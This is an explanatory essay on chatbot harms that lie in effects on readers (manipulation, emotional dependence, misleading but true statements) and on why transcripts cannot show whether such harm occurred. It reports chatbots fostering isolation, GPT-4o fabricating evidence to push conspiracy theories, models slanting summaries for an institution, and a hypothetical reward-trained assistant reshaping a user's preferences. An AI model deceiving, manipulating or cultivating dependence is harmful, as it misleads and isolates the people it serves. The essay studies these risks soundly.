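# AI harms that consist in effects on people rather than in what the output says

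## What does it mean for a harm to lie in an output's effects?

Most work on the safety of chatbots and other systems built on large language models starts with people, or other models, reading what a system wrote and deciding whether it should have written it. This works well for dangerous instructions, slurs and plain errors, but much less well for manipulation, emotional dependence and slowly acquired false beliefs, where the harm consists in what happens to the reader.

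Suppose a chatbot gives one user working instructions for making a poison. Another user writes late at night that nobody has called in weeks, and the chatbot replies warmly that it is always glad to hear from them and can be the one place they turn to. A toxicologist can read the poison instructions and confirm that they would work without meeting the person who asked. Nobody can tell from reading the warm reply whether it did harm, because the same words may have helped the lonely user sleep better and call a sister the next morning, or may have led them to stop calling anyone.

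That reply is invented, but real chatbots have given similar ones. Participants in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) described companion chatbots that presented themselves as the only ones who could truly understand the user. When one participant's parents did not support her going to a concert, her companion said they might not understand how precious that kind of fulfilment was to her. A participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) admitted feeling sad about venting to an AI "because it feels like I have no one else". Users report quite different effects. In the survey for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), some said a chatbot made them feel less alone, while one had come to depend on chatbots so much that it got in the way of seeking help from friends, family or professionals.

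Judging the warm reply to be bad requires a prediction about how such words tend to affect lonely people, even if a decent friend would never say them. The chatbot's maker might well agree that the reply is bad. In OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), one model reply to a user who prefers talking to AIs over people says the chatbot is there "to add to the good things people give you, not replace them". This is probably the better reply, but the prediction behind that judgement can be right for most lonely people and wrong for the user who wrote in. The clinicians who graded replies for OpenAI also sometimes disagreed about which were desirable.

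### Content harm and effect harm

The poison recipe is a case of *content harm*, which a reader can recognise by inspecting the output. *Effect harm* exists only if the output changes a person's beliefs, wishes, behaviour or wellbeing for the worse. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024) make nearly the same distinction in *Towards Interactive Evaluations for Interaction Harms in Human-AI Systems*. They point out that classifying a text is enough to check it for illegal content, but classifying a reply as friendly or empathetic does not show whether it fostered an unhealthy dependence. Dependence is a fact about the user, and an evaluator would have to establish that the reply caused it.

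In a sense, the recipe's harm also lies in its effects, because it poisons no one unless someone follows it. The two cases differ in how much a judge has to know about the reader. The recipe is dangerous because of its chemistry, and equally dangerous in the hands of anyone able to follow it. The warm reply has no comparable property, so whether it is dangerous depends on who reads it and what they do next.

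Inspecting an output includes reading the conversation around it. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives an example. The model answers a user who asks for the volume of a spherical bomb one metre in radius, which is school geometry, but refuses a user who asks for help building the same bomb and wants the volume in order to buy enough explosives. The formula is identical, and the judgement depends on the user's stated intent, which anyone can read in the conversation. Such context makes the content harder to judge, but doesn't require a judgement about what happens later in somebody's life.

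The philosopher J. L. Austin drew a related distinction, for speech in general, between what a speaker does in saying something, such as warning someone, and what the speaker brings about by saying it, such as alarming them. A speaker alarms a listener only if the listener in fact becomes alarmed, and an effect harm likewise occurs only if the output has that effect on someone.

Many outputs contain a checkable error and can also cause harm through their effects. Suppose a chatbot says that paracetamol is safe at any dose. Any pharmacist can confirm that this is false, and a safety team can log the error without knowing who saw it. But the claim injures someone only if they believe it and take too many tablets. Similarly, Ibrahim and colleagues note that detecting racial bias in a model does not show that the bias shifted anyone's decision. In these mixed cases, the error or bias is often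 reason enough to fix the system, so it matters less that the effects cannot be checked. Cases like the warm reply are harder because they contain no error to find.

Some cases are harder still because the harm develops over time. *Affective AI Safety* (Ifländer, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes harm triggered by a single wrongful response from harm caused by prolonged exposure, where a reviewer may have no single output to flag. As a precedent, it cites a recommendation system that showed a teenager more than 20,000 pieces of self-harm content before the teenager's suicide, though a reviewer might well object to much of that material piece by piece. A clearer example is the kind of case Ibrahim and colleagues call compositional, in which each reply looks benign and the worry is the same pattern repeated across a whole conversation. Reading the full transcript would reveal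 the pattern but would not establish how it affected the user.

### Persuasion, manipulation, deception and coercion

Changing someone's mind is usually harmless and often kind, so defining effect harm requires a standard for when a belief has changed for the worse. It also requires terms for the different ways of changing a belief. Much of the current vocabulary comes from two papers led by researchers at Google DeepMind.

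*A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (El-Sayed, Akbulut et al., 2024) uses *influence* as the broadest term. *Persuasion* is influence that aims to change what a person believes or does and that the person can, at least in theory, resist. *Coercion* works through incentives that a person cannot resist, such as an imminent threat of bodily injury. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) describes coercion as a forced restriction of someone's choices.

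Persuasion can be rational or manipulative, depending on how it treats the person's judgement. *Rational persuasion* works through reasons the person can examine, such as relevant facts, sound arguments and trustworthy evidence. Akbulut and colleagues add that the persuader's goals are open, and that the attempt succeeds only if the evidence survives the person's scrutiny. *Manipulation* bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason about the matter, either by exploiting biases and mental shortcuts or by misrepresenting the facts. *Deception* is manipulation that deliberately causes false beliefs. Much manipulation involves no deception. For example, a person can be shamed into donating without holding any false beliefs.

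For example, the operator of a savings app might want customers to move their money into a riskier fund. A chatbot that sets out the fund's past returns along with the chance of loss is persuading rationally. One that hints that only timid people pick the steadier fund is manipulating, and one that makes up the returns is deceiving. If the chatbot could freeze a customer's account until they agreed, doing so would be coercion. In practice, rational persuasion, manipulation and deception tend to occur together. El-Sayed and colleagues mention a fitness coach who cites good evidence for exercise and shames the client about their body in the same session.

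Manipulation is harder to define than these definitions suggest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) sorts most accounts into three families, and each has trouble with some ordinary example. If manipulation has to bypass reasoning entirely, as people imagine subliminal advertising does, then hardly anything qualifies. If it has to be hidden, then nagging and guilt trips don't count, because their targets usually know what is going on. Accounts based on trickery have trouble with peer pressure, which need not involve any falsehood. Accounts based on pressure handle that case better, as well as the case of a doctor who lets a patient see that she will be upset if he refuses a drug, but they do little to explain why a smooth liar is manipulative. Some philosophers have concluded that no definition will cover every case. A rough definition may be enough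 for judging AI outputs, provided it includes influence that weakens reasoning without bypassing it entirely.

Intention is a more practical difficulty. Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as *deliberately* getting around a person's capacity to reason, but it is unclear what would make a language model's output deliberate. The Encyclopedia considers an algorithm that tries out variations of a platform's interface and keeps whatever raises engagement. The algorithm could easily settle on features that people would call manipulative if a designer had chosen them on purpose. Philosophers have variously suggested dropping the requirement of intent, denying that such a system manipulates, allowing that it does so in a looser sense, or asking whether its designers took enough care. El-Sayed and colleagues largely avoid the problem by defining manipulative *outputs* as those likely to change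 someone by exploiting biases or misrepresenting information, in ways likely to degrade the person's decision-making. This definition seems more useful for harms to the reader, since a lack of intent doesn't make the reader any better off.

### Process harm and outcome harm

Both papers also distinguish *process harm*, the wrong done by a manipulative attempt itself, whether or not it works, from *outcome harm*, the damage done when an attempt changes a person's belief or action to their detriment.

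Process harm and outcome harm can each occur without the other. If a chatbot selling vitamins falsely claims that an offer ends in ten minutes, and the customer dismisses the claim and closes the window, there is process harm but no outcome harm. El-Sayed and colleagues imagine the reverse case, in which an AI gives someone honest, well-supported reasons to eat more healthily, and the person later develops an eating disorder without having been manipulated.

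For Akbulut and colleagues, an attempt at manipulation does outcome harm when it succeeds and the change it produces is against the person's interests. So manipulation can succeed without doing outcome harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a man who uses a manipulative tactic to keep a friend from going back to an abusive partner. Many would say that he did right on balance but that an honest way of helping would have been better, and "process harm" is the term for this remaining unease. Not everyone feels it. Shlomo Cohen argues that manipulation is not even typically bad, and Sophie Gibert argues that when it is wrong, it is wrong only because it violates some other right. El-Sayed and colleagues say there is widespread consensus against the process harms of manipulation, which is probably true of the flagrant cases and less so of the mild ones.

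Process harm is only roughly the same as content harm. A false deadline or an appeal to guilt appears in the text, but the deadline is manipulative only if the offer does not really end in ten minutes. The process also depends partly on the listener. El-Sayed and colleagues note that a sound argument is no longer rational persuasion if it uses technical language the listener cannot follow. Outcome harm is narrower than effect harm because it presupposes an attempt to persuade, and the reply to the lonely user may not have been an attempt at anything.

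### The failure witness

Failures are easier to confirm in ordinary software testing. Suppose a program for booking appointments crashes whenever someone enters 29 February. Discovering this might take weeks of testing, but anyone can confirm it in a few seconds by entering the date, without having to trust the person who found the bug or know how they found it. The date is a *failure witness*, a piece of evidence that lets anyone easily confirm that a system failed.

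A single example can also prove a content harm. A tester may try thousands of phrasings before a model gives a recipe for a poison, but the successful prompt and the reply fit on a page, and a toxicologist who reads that page knows that the model failed. The model may refuse the same prompt the next day, since language models often answer the same question differently, but the saved reply is still a failure. Checking takes more work than it does with the booking program, and it requires an expert, but it is still far less work than the search.

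A saved copy of the lonely user's message and the warm reply shows what the model wrote, but not whether anyone is worse off for it. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) studies how AI conversations can distort people's beliefs, value judgements and actions. It distinguishes the *potential* for such distortion, which a transcript can show, from distortion that has actually occurred. Occasionally a transcript also contains evidence of actual distortion, because the user comes back and writes something like "I can't believe I listened to what you said". This evidence is weak, since it depends on the user noticing the distortion, returning and being right about the cause. Sharma and colleagues also stress that a conversation without any such remark does not show that nothing happened.

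When the harm is in a person's mind, what, if anything, can take the place of the witness? The question arises in three kinds of case. In a single persuasive conversation, someone talks to a model once and comes away with a different opinion or choice. In covert steering, a model works towards a goal the user does not know about, possibly without saying anything false. In slow distortion, many conversations, each unremarkable, gradually leave a person with beliefs or habits they would not otherwise have had.

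## Why can reading the output not show whether harm occurred?

The verdict on a poison recipe depends only on the text and some public facts of chemistry. An effect harm depends instead on a comparison between two states of a person. Let Y stand for whatever matters about the reader, such as how strongly they believe a false claim on a scale from 0 to 100. The effect of an output on that reader is then

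Y(with the output) − Y(without the output).

The second term is the *counterfactual*, meaning what would have happened to the same person without the AI's output.

Suppose a chatbot tells three people that a common vaccine causes infertility, and each then rates how likely the claim is to be true, from 0 to 100. A nurse who knows the research says 5, as she would have anyway. A student who had never thought about it says 50, but would otherwise have said 20. A new father also says 50, but if the chatbot had been offline, he would have asked on a forum full of people who are certain of the claim, and would have said 70. The same false sentence had no effect on the nurse, raised the student's rating by 30 points, and left the father 20 points closer to the truth than he would have been. A safety team would be right to log the error, but the log entry would look the same for all three. The effect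 also depends on when it is measured. If the student asks her doctor a week later, her rating may fall back to 20.

### Only one of the two outcomes ever happens

Statisticians call the two terms *potential outcomes*. In *Statistics and Causal Inference* (1986), Holland set out a simple version of the framework, which he traced to Rubin's *Estimating Causal Effects of Treatments in Randomized and Nonrandomized Studies* (1974). He called its central difficulty, that nobody can observe both outcomes for the same person, the *fundamental problem of causal inference*. If a child spends a year on a new arithmetic programme and then takes a test, nobody can find out what that child would have scored after a year of the standard programme.

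A company could record everything a user did for a year after a conversation and still not observe what the user would have done without that conversation.

People routinely make causal judgements about single cases, and they are often right. In Holland's example, someone who flicks a switch and sees the light come on concludes that the switch caused it, because they assume the room would otherwise have stayed dark. That assumption is usually safe, but it would be doubtful if the light had been flickering on and off all evening.

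In some cases of AI persuasion, cause and effect are nearly as clear as with the light switch. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which people discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot that argued for or against it. One participant gave a 49% rating to the claim that the government spreads chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. The rating rose to 99% after a short conversation in which GPT-4o supplied fabricated evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the falsehoods. The first conversation almost certainly contributed to the rise, but we can be confident of this only because we know how other people behave when no chatbot is arguing with them. Costello and colleagues left out a control group with no persuasive conversation because,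 in earlier experiments, people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated hardly changed their beliefs. We have no such evidence to go with the transcript of the warm reply to the lonely user in the previous section. Loneliness rises and falls for many reasons over a year, and nobody knows what that user's year would otherwise have been like.

Holland also stressed that an effect is always relative to some alternative. The measured effect of an output can change depending on whether the alternative is silence, a web search or a different chatbot. Akbulut and colleagues compared conversations with an AI against static cards that were themselves one-sided. In their health experiments, a chatbot with a hidden goal but no instruction to manipulate was *less* likely than the cards to strengthen people's existing preferences. That result doesn't show how the chatbot would have compared with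 no information.

### A hundred readers

Holland described a "statistical solution" to the fundamental problem, which estimates the *average effect* across many people instead of the effect on each person. Researchers randomly choose who reads the message. Because the choice is random, the two groups' average beliefs would have been about the same without the message, so the difference between the averages afterwards estimates the message's average effect.

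An average can hide a good deal. Suppose 100 people read the same message about a false claim and rate their belief in it from 0 to 100:

| Number of readers | Belief without the message | Belief with the message | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 65 | +30 |
| 20 | 65 | 35 | −30 |
| 60 | 50 | 50 | 0 |

The message misled 20 people, but its average effect is zero because the 600 points that some readers gained cancel the 600 that others lost.

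The transcript contains only the message, which is identical for all 100 readers, so even a careful critic could not work out the table from it.

A before-and-after survey would show 20 people moving up and 20 moving down. In this example the message caused those changes, since everyone's belief would have stayed the same without it. But the survey would look the same if the message had done nothing and 40 people had changed their minds over a news story that afternoon. Using the survey as evidence about the message requires two assumptions that Holland stated for comparisons of this kind: the person's answer would not have changed over time on its own, and answering the question once did not affect the second answer.

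A randomised trial controls for the news story, because the story would reach both groups equally. Suppose the researchers recruit many people like these, show the message to half of them, and ask everyone's opinion once, at the end. In both groups, a fifth of people answer 35, a fifth answer 65 and the rest answer 50. The averages and spreads match, and the researchers correctly report an average effect of zero.

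The trial still doesn't show how many people the message misled. If anyone who scores above 50 counts as a believer, one person in five is a believer in each group. The believers who read the message might all have believed the claim anyway, in which case it misled nobody. Or they might all believe it because of the message, while an equal number of other readers would have believed it had they not read the message. The trial is compatible with any number of misled readers from 0 to 20 in every hundred, and recruiting more people would not narrow the range. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) explains that a trial shows the outcomes in each group but not how to match outcomes in one group with those in the other. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derived general formulas for the range. In one of his examples, half the users shown a website's old design click, and so do half of those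 shown the new one. The redesign may have affected nobody, or it may have caused half of the users to click and stopped the other half from clicking.

Asking everyone's opinion before the message as well as after it would help a lot. The people who never saw the message would give the same answer twice, which would suggest that beliefs don't change on their own. The researchers could then attribute every change in the other group to the message and recover the exact count of 20. But Kallus proved that an exact count is possible only if, among people with the same measurements, the outcome never varies in at least one of the two conditions. Real belief ratings vary from one hour to the next, so good measurements usually narrow the range of possible counts without reducing it to a single number.

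Differences in personal traits can also shrink the average effect. In the conspiracy experiments, people who trusted AI more shifted their beliefs more readily toward whichever side the chatbot argued. Suppose all 20 misled readers in the table trusted AI and the 20 who moved away from the falsehood did not. Separate averages for trusting and distrusting readers would then show a harmful effect that the overall average hid.

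Whether the hidden 20 matter depends partly on what harm means. *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024) distinguishes two senses in which a drug can do harm. In the interventionist sense, it does harm if it leads to more expected deaths in some identifiable group of patients. In the counterfactual sense, it does harm if there is any chance that it kills a patient who would otherwise have lived, even if it saves just as many others. Effect harm, as the previous section defined it, is counterfactual. A regulator choosing between two chatbots might reasonably care more about group averages. But a person whom a chatbot talked into a bad investment still has a complaint even if other customers did well. For that person, as Holland wrote, the average "may be irrelevant, no matter how carefully we estimate it".

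Trials can still establish harm when the average effect is harmful, whereas an average effect of zero does not settle whether anyone was harmed. If 30% of the people who read the message end up believing the false claim, compared with 20% of those who did not read it, then, chance aside, at least 10 in every hundred readers believe it because of the message. The trial does not identify which readers these are.

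### True sentences that mislead

A reader can come to believe something false from an output even if every sentence in it is true, so fact-checking the output cannot rule out that it misled someone.

The most popular story on Facebook in the lead-up to the 2020 US election was a true report about military ballots found in the rubbish. Its headline did not mention that there were only nine, seven of them votes for Donald Trump. The social scientist Jennifer Allen gives this example in Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* (2024), an account of her research on COVID-19 vaccine stories. In *Quantifying the impact of misinformation and vaccine-skeptical content on Facebook*, Allen, Watts and Rand (2024) estimated that stories casting doubt on the vaccines, but not flagged by fact-checkers, lowered Facebook users' intention to get vaccinated by about 2.3 percentage points, 46 times the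 effect of flagged posts. One widely read example was a true newspaper report of a doctor who died shortly after his vaccination. The flagged falsehoods were more persuasive per view, but the accurate stories did more damage overall because far more people saw them.

Chatbots can mislead in the same way, by supporting a false conclusion with claims that would nearly all pass a fact-check. In one experiment, Costello and colleagues instructed GPT-4o to argue for conspiracy theories using only accurate claims. About 6% of its supporting claims were clearly false, compared with 23% without the instruction. Belief in the theories, nine in ten of which were false, still rose by 4.6 points, compared with 11.9 without the instruction. The remaining false claims may explain some of that rise, but in all three experiments that used GPT-4o, belief also rose in the quarter of conversations with the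 most accurate claims. The researchers distinguish the *local* truth of each claim from the *global* truth of the conclusion that the claims support, and suspect that the two are only weakly related.

A checker could judge the output as a whole instead of judging each sentence separately. *RCMN* (2026), a scheme for classifying misleading messages, includes a category for accurate statements that encourage a conclusion the evidence doesn't support. Anyone who knows there were nine ballots can see what is wrong with the headline, so misleading selection is partly a matter of content.

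Giannouris, Kabir and Ananiadou (2026), in *JANUS*, found that slant can be very hard to see from the output alone. They gave 12 configurations of language models three facts in favour of a decision, such as buying a financial product, and three against it. Each model wrote a neutral summary and another on behalf of an institution with a goal, such as increasing take-up. Across 160 scenarios, the institution's goal made almost no difference to which facts the models included. On average, the gap between the shares of favourable and unfavourable facts in the summary widened by at most 0.03, whereas dropping a single unfavourable fact would have widened it by 0.33. The slant came mostly from order and wording. Favourable facts tended to appear earlier, and a maximum cost of $8,900 might become "just $8,900".

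Most of these summaries would pass a fact-check, and most would also pass a check for omissions. Giannouris and colleagues could measure the slant because they had the complete list of facts and a neutral summary by the same model, neither of which a bank's customer has. Their method detects slant in the text, but it doesn't show whether anyone decided differently because of it. An actuary may notice at once that "just $8,900" is slanted, while a first-time buyer may not.

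### A statistical record in place of a witness

If no transcript can show that this kind of harm occurred, the best available substitute is a statistical record from an experiment. A good record includes a plan registered before the researchers collected the data, the data themselves, and the analysis code. Registering the plan makes it harder for researchers to try many analyses and report whichever one gave a striking result. Costello and colleagues registered plans for three of their four experiments. The experiment with the accuracy instruction repeated a registered design with only the chatbot's instructions changed, but it had no registration of its own, so the researchers label all its results exploratory.

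Anyone with the files can recheck a record by running the code and seeing whether the published numbers come out. Producing a record is harder because it takes many participants. Costello and colleagues needed 3,996 and Akbulut and colleagues 10,101, and showing that an effect is absent can take even more.

Readers also have to trust the record in a way that they don't have to trust a failure witness. In 2014 *Science* published a study by Michael LaCour and Donald Green reporting that a conversation of about 20 minutes with a gay canvasser produced large improvements in voters' feelings towards gay people, lasting more than a year. LaCour had registered the study in advance, according to UNC's *High profile study on attitude change concerning gay marriage*, and posted the data. Broockman, Kalla and Aronow (2015) reran one of the study's main analyses in *Irregularities in LaCour (2014)*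 and got exactly the published figure of 6.8 points.

They also concluded that nobody had collected the data the way the study described. The voters supposedly came from Los Angeles County, yet their opening answers were statistically indistinguishable from those in an existing national survey. The later answers looked like the opening ones with random noise added, and none of the thousands of voters departed noticeably from that pattern.

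Broockman and Kalla discovered the problem when they tried to extend the study. They launched a similar survey and got a much lower response rate than LaCour had reported. They then contacted the firm they believed had run the original survey, and it had never heard of the project. They found most of the irregularities only after that, when they went back to the data. *Science* retracted the study within weeks. In *Editorial retraction*, McNutt (2015) wrote that the journal did so because the study had misrepresented its payments to participants and its funding, and added that LaCour had not produced the original survey data. LaCour did not agree to the retraction.

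Research on AI has since had a similar problem. In MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record*, the economists Daron Acemoglu and David Autor say they have "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" used in a widely discussed paper on how AI affects scientific discovery.

Entering 29 February into the faulty booking program from the previous section makes it fail again, but rerunning LaCour's code only repeats the arithmetic. To see whether the persuasion itself happens again, researchers have to recruit new people, at roughly the original cost. If they are studying an AI system, they may also no longer be able to test the same model. While Costello and colleagues were still collecting data, Google replaced one of the models they were studying with a newer version. Sharing data doesn't rule out fabrication, but it does make it easier to catch. The evidence against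 LaCour's study came largely from the files he had shared.

### Could a good enough model of the reader make the text checkable?

A safety team could perhaps check the text for harm if it had a good enough model of the person reading it. Given the output and everything relevant about the reader, the model would predict the reader's outcome with and without the output, and the difference would be the output's effect. Allen and colleagues did something similar when they estimated the average effects of 13,206 links by combining experiments on 18,725 people with crowdsourcing and machine learning.

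The objection is correct in principle, but Kallus's result suggests that the model would need to predict without error what each person would believe in at least one of the two conditions. A less accurate model might still be very useful for comparing chatbots or finding vulnerable groups, but it would give only probabilities for individuals. Language models that stand in for human users are still far from that accuracy. When Akbulut and colleagues replaced their participants with simulated ones, the chatbot used manipulative tactics more often, probably because the simulated people behaved differently in conversation.

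Nobody can check the model's prediction of what a person who has read the message would have believed without it. Confidence in the model therefore has to come from a statistical record of experiments on other people, which still requires trusting whoever collected the data. The model would also need data on what the reader believed beforehand and what they would otherwise have read, so a safety team would have to examine the reader's life as well as the output.

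### Is the difference only one of degree?

Even a poison recipe does harm only if someone follows it, and if the poisoner already had the same recipe from a library book, the chatbot's copy may have changed nothing. Reading the recipe can't show whether a model's answers have increased the number of poisonings, because that depends on how many would have happened without those answers.

This objection is largely right, and it applies to every output. The recipe is easier to judge because knowing that it would work is reason enough to withhold it. That judgement assumes that one unit responds like another, which Holland called *unit homogeneity*. The assumption is very safe for batches of chemicals but plainly false for lonely people reading a warm reply.

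The difference is one of degree, and some effect harms can be judged from the text almost as well as the recipe can. A message urging a suicidal person to go ahead is dangerous to almost anyone in that state, and a safety team would be right to block it without testing its effects first. The warm reply is much harder to judge from the text, because readers differ so much that we can infer little about any one of them from a judgement about people in general.

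## When does a changed belief count as harm?

Even if an experiment could measure exactly how far an output moved one person's belief, it would not show whether the change was bad for that person, since people's beliefs also change when they learn something.

Costello and colleagues found that misleading people and informing them can shift their beliefs by about the same amount. In their experiments, each participant chose a conspiracy theory and rated its truth from 0 to 100. The researchers kept only people who answered between 25 and 75, then randomly decided whether the chatbot would promote or debunk the theory in a conversation that typically lasted five to ten minutes.

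The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards. On average, belief rose by 13.6 points when the chatbot promoted the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it debunked the theory. Standard GPT-4o produced similar shifts, with a fall of 12.9 points after debunking. In both experiments, the difference in size between the rise and the fall could have been due to chance. But very large shifts were more common after debunking. In the first experiment, 16% of the debunking group changed their belief by at least 40 points, compared with 7% of the promoting group.

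A later experiment used four newer models. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 shifted people's belief by 16 to 25 points in whichever direction the researchers had chosen. GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories even when told to promote them, and belief fell by 14 points among the people it was supposed to convince.

Participants in that experiment also wrote a social media post about their theory, before and after the conversation, and said how likely they would be to publish it. After debunking, the share of people willing to publish a post supporting the theory fell by 24 percentage points, and the share willing to publish one against it rose by 22. Promotion had much weaker effects. The share willing to publish a supporting post rose by about 9 points with Claude and Grok, which could be due to chance, and hardly changed with Gemini. Nobody published anything, but if their answers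 reflect what they would do, a chatbot can substantially change someone's private beliefs while barely changing what they share. How much harm the promoting chatbots did depends partly on whether we count harm to the participants or to potential readers of the posts.

### Accuracy

Most people would say the chatbots that promoted the theories did harm because they moved people away from the truth. By that standard, promotion was harmful in nearly every case, since most of the theories were false, but debunking was also harmful in the roughly 2% of cases where the theory was true.

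Developers can also act on this standard. Instructing GPT-4o to use only accurate claims made it much less effective at promoting conspiracies, but it remained nearly as effective at debunking them, lowering belief by 11 points. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory using only accurate claims, it didn't really try to. Often the facts it brought up led it to argue against the theory instead, and belief fell by 14 points in those conversations.

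But false evidence can also lead a person to a true belief. The researchers had allowed the debunking chatbots to invent evidence too, and in the first experiment about 12% of the claims these chatbots made to support their case were false. Someone who drops a false theory because of an invented study now has a more accurate view of the theory but a false belief about the study. Whether that person is better off overall depends on how much each belief matters as well as how accurate it is.

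Accuracy is even less help when a disagreement is about values. *DeliberationBench* (Hewitt, Kroner Dale and de Font-Reaulx, 2026) includes a policy proposal that the government give every adult $1,000 a month. A fact-checker can correct a chatbot that misstates the cost, but cannot look up how much the cost matters compared with the security the money would bring. A chatbot could lead many people to support or oppose the proposal using only true claims, and we could not tell from their accuracy whether people's views had changed for the worse.

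### The person's own interests and judgement

Another option is to ask whether the change was good for the person, which is how Akbulut and colleagues define outcome harm. This works well for a customer who loses money on an investment that a chatbot made up, but less well when people disagree about what is good for someone. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the hypothetical example of Alice, who has health problems and asks an AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. The assistant's training rewards it for her future satisfaction, and soothing her worries satisfies her more than constantly encouraging her to eat better. Alice ends up eating fast food without guilt, and is truly satisfied. Her doctor would probably say that the assistant had harmed her, but Alice, whose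 life it is, would disagree.

Perhaps Alice should judge whether the change harmed her, once she has had time to reflect, but the assistant has also influenced how she judges. The conspiracy experiments contain a milder example of this problem. In the first one, participants rated the chatbot that promoted conspiracy theories 6.2 out of 10 for telling them things they had not heard before, and the chatbot that debunked them 5.1. They also rated the promoting chatbot's arguments as stronger, and thought the two about equally unbiased. Costello and colleagues pooled all four experiments and report slightly better overall ratings for the debunking chatbot, which is hard to reconcile with the results of the separate experiments. Either way, asking people how good the conversation was would have been a poor way to find out whom the chatbot had misled.

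A better test might be whether people still hold the new belief once they know how they came by it. The researchers did something like this for ethical reasons. They told everyone in the promoting groups that the chatbot might have used false information, and had a second chatbot rebut its false claims. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points, to 5.8 points below where it had started. In the last experiment, people whom a chatbot had talked *out* of a theory mostly kept their new view after a similar correction.

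This is encouraging, but the correction was also an attempt at persuasion. If it had only removed the effect of the false evidence, belief should have returned to its starting point, but it fell lower. Some of the drop may have come from new arguments or from annoyance at having been lied to. The correction also came within minutes, and someone who has held a belief for a year and made friends who share it might reflect on it very differently.

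### What people conclude after balanced deliberation

Hewitt and colleagues compare chatbots with *deliberative polls*, a method that the political scientist James Fishkin developed, to avoid relying on the judgement of the person a chatbot has just influenced. Organisers ask a random sample of citizens for their opinions and give them balanced briefing materials. The participants then discuss the issues in small groups, question competing experts, and give their opinions again. People who disagree about the right answer might still agree that this is a fair way of reaching one.

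The researchers took 65 proposals from four American deliberative polls and had 4,088 Americans each chat with one of six models. About three quarters discussed some of the proposals, and the rest talked about travel. Nobody had told the models to persuade anyone, yet about 44% of the people who discussed the proposals said the conversation had changed their views. Proposals that gained support in the polls also tended to gain support after the chatbot conversations. The travel group didn't show this pattern, so it seems to have come from discussing the issues.

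However, the chatbot conversations left the average gap between Democrats and Republicans about the same, whereas the deliberative polls had narrowed it by 0.31 points. Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models may have told users what they wanted to hear more than a human opponent would have, though they did not test this.

The benchmark compares only the average opinions people end up with. A chatbot that lied to people could match the polls perfectly if its lies happened to push opinions in the same direction. Hewitt and colleagues accept that similar results need not come from similar processes, and advise against training models to match the polls. They also point out that a chatbot might depart from a poll because it gave people better information, and that somebody has to choose what goes into the briefing materials. Polls also go out of date, which is why the researchers left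 out immigration. The benchmark seems very useful for checking how a widely used model influences political opinion, but it is little help in Alice's case because there is no deliberative poll on what she should have for dinner.

### Worse off than what?

All of these standards need a baseline for comparison. On the *comparative account* of harm, an output harms someone if it leaves them worse off than they would otherwise have been. This is the comparison from the previous section, with Y measuring how well off the person is. The account does not settle which alternative should be the baseline.

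The people whom the first chatbot misled and the second corrected ended up with a belief in a mostly false set of theories that was 5.8 points lower than when they began. Judged by accuracy, they were better off than if they had never taken part. But they did worse than the people who talked to the debunking chatbot, whose belief fell by 12.1 points.

A similar problem arises whenever a company slants useful information. Suppose a bank's chatbot gives a customer a slanted summary of a loan, and she makes a better choice than she would have with no summary but a worse one than she would have with a neutral summary. The bank will want to compare her with customers who got no summary. She may reasonably reply that the baseline should be a neutral summary, because she was entitled to one. She is probably right, but a trial can only estimate the difference between two alternatives and cannot establish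 which one she was owed.

Carroll and colleagues define an AI's influence relative to how the person's wishes would have developed if the system had done nothing, and admit that this baseline is hard to determine in practice. It is unclear what the baseline would be for someone who uses chatbots every day, because without this chatbot they might have asked another.

Harms that would have happened anyway cause a different problem, which philosophers call *pre-emption*. Suppose a chatbot persuades a man to put his savings into a fraudulent fund on Monday. If it hadn't, his brother-in-law would have talked him into the same fund on Tuesday. The man is no worse off than he would have been without the chatbot, so on the comparative account the chatbot did not harm him. His brother-in-law didn't harm him either, because the money was already gone by Tuesday.

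One response is to drop the comparison and say that an output harms someone if it causes them to be in a bad state. This gives the right answer about the savings but seems to give the wrong one about the father in the previous section. A chatbot left him half-believing a falsehood that he would otherwise have believed more strongly. The comparative account is probably better for a regulator deciding whether people would be better off without a product, but worse for deciding whether this particular man has a complaint.

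### Old wishes or new ones?

Choosing a baseline is even harder when an AI changes what a person wants, because the person then judges the outcome differently. Carroll and colleagues formalize this problem. In a simplified version of their notation, R(θ, a) is the value that someone in state of mind θ places on an AI's action a. An ordinary model of what a person wants keeps θ fixed, but in theirs θ can change over time, including as a result of the AI's actions.

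In their example, an AI can show Bob conspiracy content, which would turn him into a conspiracy theorist. Bob as he is now values this at −100. Once converted, he would value each further helping at +100. The best policy for the AI depends on which Bob does the scoring:

| Whose wishes count | What the AI maximises | What it does to Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Bob at the start | the sum of R(θ₀, aₜ) | leaves him alone |
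| Bob at each moment | the sum of R(θₜ, aₜ) | converts him, if there are at least three rounds |
| Bob at the end | the sum of R(θ_H, aₜ) | converts him, even if there is only one round |

In the middle row, conversion loses 100 points in the first round and gains 100 in each later round, so it produces a net gain from the third round onwards.

Going by a person's old wishes has its own hard cases. If Bob is already a conspiracy theorist when the AI learns what he wants, the AI will work to keep him one, even if he later has doubts. Carroll and colleagues also adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, though he would hate the life once he had it. An assistant that followed his old wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there even though he was miserable.

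They examine eight standards and find a flaw in each. The most cautious standard lets an AI act only if every version of the person that its actions could bring about would rate the result at least as highly as inaction. That protects Bob, but it would also rule out much teaching and therapy, since some versions of a person would rather not have changed.

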